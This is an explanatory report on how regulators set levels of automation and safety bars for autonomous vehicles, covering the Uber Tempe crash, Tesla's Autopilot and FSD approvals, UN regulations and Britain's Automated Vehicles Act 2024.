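# How much automation regulators should accept, and how safe autonomous systems must be compared with humans

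## Degrees of automation, human roles and ways to set a safety bar

Automation means that a machine does on its own something that a person used to do. This is roughly the definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard on human factors, and it covers a lift without an attendant as well as a car without a driver. Most such changes need nobody's permission, but a regulator often has to approve them where a mistake can kill people or deprive them of their rights. The regulator then has to decide what part a person must still play and how well the machine must perform, usually compared with the person it replaces.

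A regulator has to decide how much automation to accept and how safe the system must be together, because each answer depends on the other. Suppose a car steers itself along motorways and makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 kilometres. A driver who watches the road catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, so an uncorrected one happens once in a million kilometres. If the regulator excuses the driver from watching, the car must make dangerous mistakes a hundred times less often to keep the road as safe as it was. If the driver is still required to watch but becomes less attentive and catches only 90 in 100, an uncorrected mistake happens once in 100,000 kilometres, ten times as often, even though the software and the rule have not changed.

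### Degrees of automation

The best-known scale comes from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways in which an operator and a computer can divide a job. In the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the scale in 2000, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
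2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. The machine narrows the options to a few.
4. The machine suggests one option.
5. The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The machine gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The machine acts, then always informs the person.
8. The machine acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The machine acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
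10. The machine decides and acts, and ignores the person.

For a regulator, the important break is between levels 5 and 6, because a level 6 system goes ahead if the person doesn't respond, even if they are busy, asleep or unsure. A level 5 system would do nothing in that case.

A single number for the degree of automation does not show which part of the work a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and allow a different degree of automation at each. A program that reads chest X-rays and drafts a finding for a doctor does much of the analysis but leaves the decisions to the doctor. If the hospital lets the same program send out normal results unread, the program also decides and acts, even though its analysis has not changed.

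For cars, industry and governments use the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. SAE's 2014 summary of the levels, *Automated driving*, had separate columns for who monitors the road and who is the fallback, meaning who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Those two columns still do most of the work:

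| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns or briefly intervenes, at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | Drives, within its operational design domain | System | Person in the driver's seat |
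| 4, high | Drives, within its operational design domain | System | System |
| 5, full | Drives anywhere a person could | System | System |

The operational design domain is the set of places, road types, weather and other conditions in which the makers built the system to operate.

The sharp division is between Levels 2 and 3, as Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver has to notice if a load falls off the truck ahead. A Level 3 car must deal with every emergency too urgent for a handover, and only then pass control to the person. It may be able to pull over by itself, but it is not guaranteed to, and might fail on a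 bridge with no shoulder, whereas a Level 4 car must bring itself to safety every time.

Levels of automation do not measure safety, and a Level 4 car can drive badly. SAE International assigns roles by what the design expects of people, so someone who ignores the road with Level 1 cruise control switched on still counts as the driver. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that car users, manufacturers and policymakers all rely on the levels, that the levels fit poorly with what these groups understand and need, and that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed that the more general scales of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems either. The scales are useful for stating who is supposed to do what, but evidence is needed to show whether people do it.

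### What the person still does

A *human in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect, like a clerk who signs every benefit decision that a program drafts. A *human on the loop* watches while the machine acts and can intervene. The driver of a Level 2 car has roughly this role. A *fallback user* does not have to watch but must take over when the system signals them to, as at Level 3.

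In *remote assistance*, staff elsewhere advise or direct a driverless vehicle. In the SAE International interview, Wendling gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car counts as Level 4. If the same person steers the car past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3.

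Some systems have *no human* in any of these roles. An airbag inflates before anyone could agree to it.

Where a person has a role, the arrangement works only if that person acts differently from the machine when the machine is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency of people to follow a machine's output when they should question it. It can lead them to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a doctor who would have spotted a tumour passes the scan because a program has marked it clear. This is one reason not to simply assume the 99 catches in 100 from the motorway example.

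In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem. *Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021), a report from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), paraphrases her as saying that engineers automate the easy tasks and leave the hard ones to people. As the machine improves, the person practises less often and has to take over at worse moments.

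### Kinds of safety bar

The simplest safety bar is a fixed failure rate, which requires no comparison with humans. Designers of rail and aircraft control systems typically aim for less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years of continuous running (Kemp, 2018, *Regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles using artificial intelligence*). For automated driving, *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) cites a European Union figure of one hazardous event in ten million hours. That rate would allow three or four hazardous events a year in a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a total of 36.5 million hours. Fraunhofer's 2025 proposal, *What is an acceptable risk?*, is much stricter and aims for "effectively no fleet incidents".

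A regulator can also limit the risk to a person instead of the failure rate of a machine. The IET describes a method from railway engineering that starts from the natural death rate among Germans aged five to fifteen, 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows any one technical system to add at most a twentieth of that risk, or 1 in 100,000. Across 80 million people, this would still permit 800 deaths a year. Burton and McDermid doubt that one rate can be enough for cars. Road conditions vary too much for test results to carry over from one setting to another, and the traffic and the software keep changing, so past data are a weak guide.

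Railways also use a comparison. Under the principle known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new guided transport system must be at least as safe as the equivalent system already in service. If the old line injures four passengers in every hundred million journeys, the new line may injure no more than four. The comparison covers the whole system, so the new doors may injure one more passenger if the new signalling injures one fewer. Aviation has a similar requirement, the *equivalent level of safety*, under which a new arrangement must be shown to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

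*Positive risk balance* is the requirement that a system cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, did much to popularize the phrase. Its second rule allows the licensing of automated systems only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If human drivers injure 100 other people over some distance, a machine must injure at most 99 over the same distance to pass. Under the third rule, technically unavoidable risks are no obstacle if the balance is positive.

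The word "promises" weakens the commission's second rule. The Open Road Law Blog objected that most of those involved already believe in the promise, and that the condition should perhaps be a verified gain. But the commission also set requirements beyond the balance of risks. Its later rules require that it always be clear whether the person or the system is in control, that designers almost eliminate the need for abrupt handovers, and that a car in an emergency reach a safe condition without human help. A car that drove more safely than the average driver but relied on a dozing passenger to take the wheel would satisfy the second rule and break the later ones.

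Some people want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen report a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues that put tolerable risk at four to five times as safe as a human driver and broadly acceptable risk at a hundred times as safe. Koopman and Widen use a figure of about one death per 74 million miles on American roads, so a vehicle five times as safe would cover 370 million miles per death, and one a hundred times as safe would cover 7.4 billion.

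British industry has long used another test, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Whoever creates the risk must take a precaution unless they can show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to the IET, UK transport planners value preventing one death at about £1.55 million. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent two deaths over the life of a fleet, a benefit of £3.1 million, and would cost £5 million. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit (an invented factor), the limit is £9.3 million and the company must fit the sensor. This holds even if its cars already drive better than any human, because the test does not compare them with human drivers.

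A *safety case* is the usual way to show that a system meets whichever safety bar applies. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Which human, and safer for whom

Whether an automated vehicle is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose 100 drivers all cover the same distance, and 90 are careful and cause 2 crashes each per million kilometres, while 10 drink or speed and cause 22 each. The average is 4. A machine that causes 3 has a positive risk balance because it crashes 25% less than the average, but it crashes 50% more than a careful driver. Any of the 90 careful drivers would make the roads more dangerous by switching to it. The machine would also fall short under British law, which uses a careful and competent driver as its benchmark.

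Drivers vary widely. According to insurance-industry figures on the Open Road Law Blog, 26.3 per 100,000 men aged 20 to 24 died in crashes in 2017, compared with 6.2 per 100,000 women aged 60 to 64, though some of that gap may reflect how much each group drives. Even a benchmark that the law accepts can mislead. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. Society tolerates 18-year-old drivers because they are few and soon improve, but a whole city of them could be more dangerous than today's traffic.

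Differences in roads and vehicles also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen note that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the turnpike. A machine no better than a person would look five times as safe if its miles came from the turnpike and the human miles from the worst roads. New cars also tend to have automatic emergency braking, which many older ones lack. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, where automatic braking accounts for the whole gain and switching on the computer driver makes each car more dangerous. They call this a risk subsidy. Comparing similar roads and vehicles avoids these distortions, but it requires far more detailed data on human crashes than a national average.

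Even a fair average can hide a group that is worse off. Suppose human driving in a city kills 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would cut occupant deaths to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, clearly passing a test based on the average, but pedestrians' risk would rise by half even though they get nothing from the ride. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who thought the public might refuse a larger trade of this kind, with 1,000 fewer occupant deaths and 100 more pedestrian deaths, despite the 900 lives saved.

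Koopman would replace the single number with several thresholds, all of which a car must meet. It must be at least as safe overall as comparable human-driven cars, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, and break no traffic rule without good reason. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2026) also proposes a set of criteria for deployment. The German commission similarly asked for cars that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

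Each extra threshold can keep out a machine that would save lives on balance. In the invented city, refusing the licence leads to thirty extra deaths a year until the developers solve the pedestrian problem. Granting it leads to ten extra pedestrian deaths a year over the same period, and probably prolongs that period, because a company that already has its licence has less reason to hurry.

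## Uber's test car and Tesla's driver assistance, where a human must watch

At Level 2, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Companies that test more advanced software often put an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road in the same way. In both cases, safety depends on a person who has almost nothing to do for most of the drive and then must react within a few seconds.

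### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

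| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | The label changes to an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
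| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The label returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The label returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path; it is too late to steer around, and a one-second delay on braking begins | Still looking down |
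| 1.0 | The delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at roughly 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

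When the software did detect an emergency, it was designed not to brake immediately. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they had added a one-second pause in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Vasquez got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By then, hard braking could not prevent it, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

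The Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British research centre Thatcham, a standard Volvo of the same model also stopped in time or slowed sharply.

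With so many safeguards gone, safety depended almost entirely on Vasquez. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

Uber had made that attention less likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors rarely checked the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

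The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported.

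### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla has sold two systems that need the same kind of supervision from ordinary customers. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, makes turns and handles junctions in cities. Both are Level 2 despite their names, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. For years Tesla checked this mainly by sensing whether the driver was putting slight force on the steering wheel. It later added a camera that monitors the driver's face.

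The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By April 2024 it had sorted 467 crashes into categories. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The regulator concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a lot of freedom but checked their attention only weakly, and that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The figures show how people crash with Autopilot, but determining whether it makes crashes more common would require comparable mileage data.

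In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them new software. The update made the attention warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to find out whether the update was enough, because some updated cars had crashed. In October 2024 it began investigating FSD as well, after crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation of FSD, after dozens of reports of cars running red lights or entering the wrong lane.

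An American jury divided the blame for one Autopilot crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His Tesla crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was at fault, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

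In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a warning that juries may not accept a strategy of blaming the driver. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and observers expected Tesla to appeal.

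Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in that case and that dozens of similar cases were pending. But in September 2025, weeks after the verdict, Tesla settled two lawsuits over 2019 crashes in California, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy. The parties usually keep the terms of such settlements confidential, so outsiders can learn little from them about what courts will expect of driver monitoring.

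### Why people are bad at watching

Vasquez and McGee both broke the rules, but Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" suggests that many careful people would also fail at the same task. She pointed out that engineers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check that it is working. She concluded from research on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over some of the monitoring, but somebody must then notice if the alarm fails.

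The research on vigilance began with Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. In an experiment published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. A person watching the road has more to hold their attention, but a good automated car makes mistakes far less often than once every two or three minutes.

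Rare mistakes are a problem because people stop looking for them. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people kept a simulated aircraft on course by hand while a program monitored its engines. Participants caught only about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The NTSB concluded that, in general, a better system makes its operator more likely to become complacent.

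This can cancel out an improvement in the software. In the motorway example from the previous section, a driver who caught 99 of every 100 mistakes left one uncorrected per million kilometres. Suppose the developers make the car ten times as reliable, and the driver relaxes and catches only 90 in 100. One mistake per million kilometres still goes uncorrected. If the driver catches only 80 in 100, two go uncorrected, twice as many as before the improvement.

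People also need time to take over after a warning. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive an automated car in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them at intervals to take control. The typical driver took about 4.5 seconds when watching the road and 6 seconds when reading, and a car at that speed travels about 190 metres in 6 seconds. The slowest took more than 20 seconds. Nothing dangerous was happening, so these drivers had no reason to hurry.

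Drivers who get less warning respond faster but often drive worse. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave distracted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but they braked more and checked their mirrors less. Five seconds is also a long warning for a city street. In the Tempe crash, 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact, and the alarm sounded only for the last 0.2.

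### Whether monitoring the driver solves the problem

Defenders of supervised systems reply that a car can now monitor whether the driver is paying attention. A camera can track the driver's eyes and trigger a warning within seconds, and the car can slow down and stop if the driver does not respond. Uber adopted a similar system after the Tempe crash. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Such a system would probably have detected that Vasquez was looking away long before the car reached Herzberg.

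Some evidence suggests that warnings change behaviour. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. After the first week they let far fewer warnings escalate. But the IIHS suspected that they had partly learned the timing of the warnings and were doing other things in between. The study was also small, and its drivers knew researchers were recording them.

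A camera can check where drivers are looking, but not whether they are ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes before it headed straight for an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 crashed while looking at the obstacle, and many had expected the car to deal with it.

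This is the most serious evidence against relying on monitoring, since the drivers showed every sign of attention that a camera could check. It does not show that monitoring is useless, because 55 drivers avoided the crash and a sleeping driver would not have. Monitoring can probably prevent the worst inattention but not make a supervising driver as ready to react as someone who is driving.

The monitoring in use also seems to miss some of the worst inattention. After people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. The number doesn't show how common this is among millions of drivers, but the monitoring should have stopped each case.

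### Regulation 171 and the European vote on Tesla

Europe regulates these systems before they reach the road, mainly through UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems. Under the regulation, the person remains the driver throughout, and the car must monitor whether that person is engaged. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says such systems normally require hands on the wheel, although regulators can already approve hands-off systems for motorways.

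Tesla argued in *Article 39* that the regulation prevented FSD from making safe, intuitive manoeuvres that it had learned from data. The company asked for exemptions to let the car start manoeuvres itself and omit reminders to hold the wheel, provided that the car could monitor the driver visually. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer ensures an equivalent level of safety.

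The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver assistance for use in the Netherlands in April 2026. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once, and RDW stresses that they remain responsible. The Next Web (2026) reported that drivers must complete a tutorial and a quiz before their first trip. If they look away and ignore the warnings, the system hands back the steering. If they still do not respond, it is designed to bring the car to a controlled stop.

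RDW first said that strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* called it "at least as safe" as the others. The second statement is closer to the legal test, but neither establishes whether people would be safer driving without such assistance. The IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance data reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

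RDW checked Tesla's statistics, made more than 1,000 test runs of its own on tracks and public roads, and required monthly instead of yearly safety reports. It also reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands, or about 600 kilometres each, without "relevant incidents". Koopman and Widen use an American rate of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, ordinary traffic would cause about 0.2 deaths over 24 million kilometres, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence of safety. It would take roughly 360 million kilometres without a death to be 95% confident that the cars' death rate was no higher than the American one.

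Tesla's own evidence is weaker. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal, examined a study that Tesla had sent to European regulators. The study compared cars using FSD under professional drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners, so any advantage might have come from the drivers. The FSD cars had also covered too few miles to compare crash rates, and Tesla instead counted behaviour such as hard braking and honking. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study provided no evidence for Tesla's claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes. This leaves the claim unproven but does not show that FSD is dangerous.

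The journalists also reviewed emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its examination, with some success. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not affect its independence. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because RDW treats much of the technical file as commercially sensitive.

In November, RDW approved a stricter limit on how far the car can exceed the speed limit, 10% instead of 50%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which is less likely to make drivers think the car can drive itself.

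Approval for the whole EU needs the support of 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the population. Prior counted 12 states in favour in late November (*Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, 2026). France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). The committee could vote on 15 December, but the European Commission has said the system needs further safety changes first (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

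The critics include the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objected that the system seems to go beyond even the looser version of Regulation 171 that is due to follow.

The European vote concerns only supervised driving. In the United States, Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee watching from inside each car, and began running some cars without one in January 2026. Claims Journal reported that by September 2026 Tesla was also rolling out the Cybercab, which is designed without a steering wheel or pedals, and already faced a regulatory investigation over it.

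### Letting the driver look away

Level 3 systems, by contrast, allow the driver to stop watching the road. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways and similar roads while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It originally limited them to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. When the person needs to take over, the car normally has to keep driving safely for at least ten seconds, then stop if nobody responds.

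Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment to take over, but not for the slowest. The stop at the end is meant for drivers who don't take over in time, but it is less reassuring on a fast motorway, where a stationary car is itself a hazard.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the criminal law match this division of work. It calls the person in the driver's seat of such a car the *user-in-charge* and gives them immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. They must still insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts, and stay fit to drive. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so within a set transition period.

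The immunity would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because it applies only when the government has authorised a car to drive itself without supervision. The driver of a Level 2 car in Britain remains liable for every mistake the software makes. Regulators therefore have reason to be strict about which level a system belongs to, since two cars may feel much the same but put their drivers in completely different legal positions.

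### Whether to allow the middle levels

A regulator could refuse to approve anything between basic assistance and cars that need no human. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, made that choice for itself in about 2013, when it gave up on a supervised motorway system after filming employees napping and using their phones at speed. The experiments on vigilance and takeover support that decision, as do the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo.

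But skipping the middle levels of automation can also cause deaths, if the person and the machine together drive more safely than the person alone. Suppose an unassisted driver makes an uncorrected dangerous mistake every 500,000 kilometres, and the software makes one every 10,000. A supervisor has to catch 98% of the software's mistakes to match the unassisted driver. One who catches 90% leaves five times as many uncorrected mistakes as the unassisted driver makes. If the software improves to one mistake every 100,000 kilometres, catching 80% is enough. A blanket ban would exclude the improved system too, even if its supervisors caught 90% of its mistakes.

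Regulators would do better to allow the middle levels within limits that depend on how ordinary drivers perform. They cannot learn this from tests with professional drivers, because professionals know the system's weaknesses and are at work. A regulator could approve the system in a few thousand customers' cars, compare them with similar cars without it on similar roads, and extend the approval only if the approved cars crash less often. RDW's monthly reports could start such a comparison, but only if RDW also collects matching data on cars without the system and lets outsiders check the results.

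The limits should also be tighter in cities than on motorways. Motorways have no junctions and few pedestrians, so an inattentive driver more often has time to recover. On a street like the one in Tempe, a person may step out only a few seconds ahead of the car. Drivers using a hands-off system therefore need to be most attentive in cities, where they have the least time to react, so hands-off city driving is the part of Tesla's application that most needs strong evidence.

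Level 3 is easier to defend where the car can handle emergencies, because it does not rely on people to watch constantly, which they do badly. But it is harder to build, and it moves liability from the customer towards the manufacturer. Mercedes, the first company to sell a Level 3 system in Germany, left it out of its revised S-Class in early 2026 after weak demand and turned to a more capable Level 2 system. If regulators allow hands-off Level 2 driving almost everywhere, other manufacturers will have a strong reason to choose Level 2 as well, since they can sell a similar experience while their customers remain responsible for mistakes.

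## The careful and competent driver as the legal standard in Britain and at the UN

When nobody in a car has to watch the road, a court can't ask whether the driver was paying attention, so the law needs a standard for the software. Britain and the United Nations both compare the software with a good human driver, described in British law as "careful and competent" and in the UN text as "competent and careful".

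### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

A car may drive itself unmonitored on British roads only if the Secretary of State for Transport authorises it. To be authorised, it must pass the *self-driving test* in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The developer must intend a feature of the car to let it travel autonomously, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally. However well it drove, a car would fail the test if its developer expected a person to watch the road.

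When judging safety, the minister must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. Under the Act, this statement aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

Driverless cars could meet the first aim, matching careful drivers, and still miss the second, making the roads safer overall. Suppose ordinary drivers have 4 crashes per million kilometres, and driverless cars have 2, like careful drivers. If driverless cars replace 200 million kilometres of ordinary driving, they prevent 400 crashes. But if cheap rides also draw people away from trains and add 300 million kilometres of new traffic, that traffic adds 600 crashes, for a net increase of 200. Testing a single car could not reveal this, which is one reason the Act also requires the minister to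 report every year on how the whole fleet performs.

The careful and competent driver was one of three standards on which the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted during the four-year review that led to the Act:

1. The car is as safe as a driver who is competent and careful.
2. It is as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault.
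3. It is safer overall than the average driver.

The three standards can give different results for a car that crashes half as often as the average driver but, once in ten million kilometres, runs a red light because of a software fault and hits someone. The car passes the third standard and fails the second. Whether it passes the first depends on whether the regulator looks at its whole record or at the red light, where a careful driver would have stopped.

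According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation paper on the principles, everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the details. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the first standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

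### "Equivalent to" or "higher than"

The Act lets ministers set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers or above it. In the draft principles of June 2026, they chose a minimum standard "equivalent to" that level.

Their main reason was that this standard is already stricter than the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. They also pointed to crash figures from the American robotaxi company Waymo as a sign that automated cars can be safer than average drivers. They added that nobody had defined a standard above careful and competent. When the government asked for examples in 2025, many of the behaviours that some people described as "higher" were ones that others had listed as careful and competent.

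Ministers also wanted to match the UN rules. A stricter British standard could force developers to meet extra requirements for one fairly small market, which would probably delay the cars and any reduction in deaths. This is a reasonable concern, but the government did not estimate the length of the delay or the number of crashes a stricter standard would prevent, so it is unclear which effect is larger. The government also cited research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, and that might bring the cars into use sooner.

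### Why there is no number

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Ministers refused, mainly because a developer seeking authorisation would not have enough data to show that it had met such a target.

The arithmetic supports them on deaths. About 1,600 people a year die on British roads over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one death per 200 million miles. A trial of 100 driverless cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 40 years to reach that distance. The government added that crash rates vary between types of road, that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that crash figures become available only after the cars are on the road.

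These objections are weaker for a target that applies after authorisation. British police record around 130,000 road casualties of all severities a year, or about one per 2.5 million miles. Ordinary traffic would produce about 20 casualties over the distance that 1,000 such cars drive in a year. That is enough to notice if the cars had half or twice as many, but not to measure a small difference. But the draft sets no numerical target for the yearly report either.

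### The ten principles

The draft describes how a careful and competent driver behaves. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable;
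8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the place where they operate.

Most of these could appear in a learner driver's handbook, but the sixth and tenth deal with problems in comparing machines with people. The sixth says a car should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users. This would count against the driverless cars in the first section's invented city, because they cut total deaths but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30 a year.

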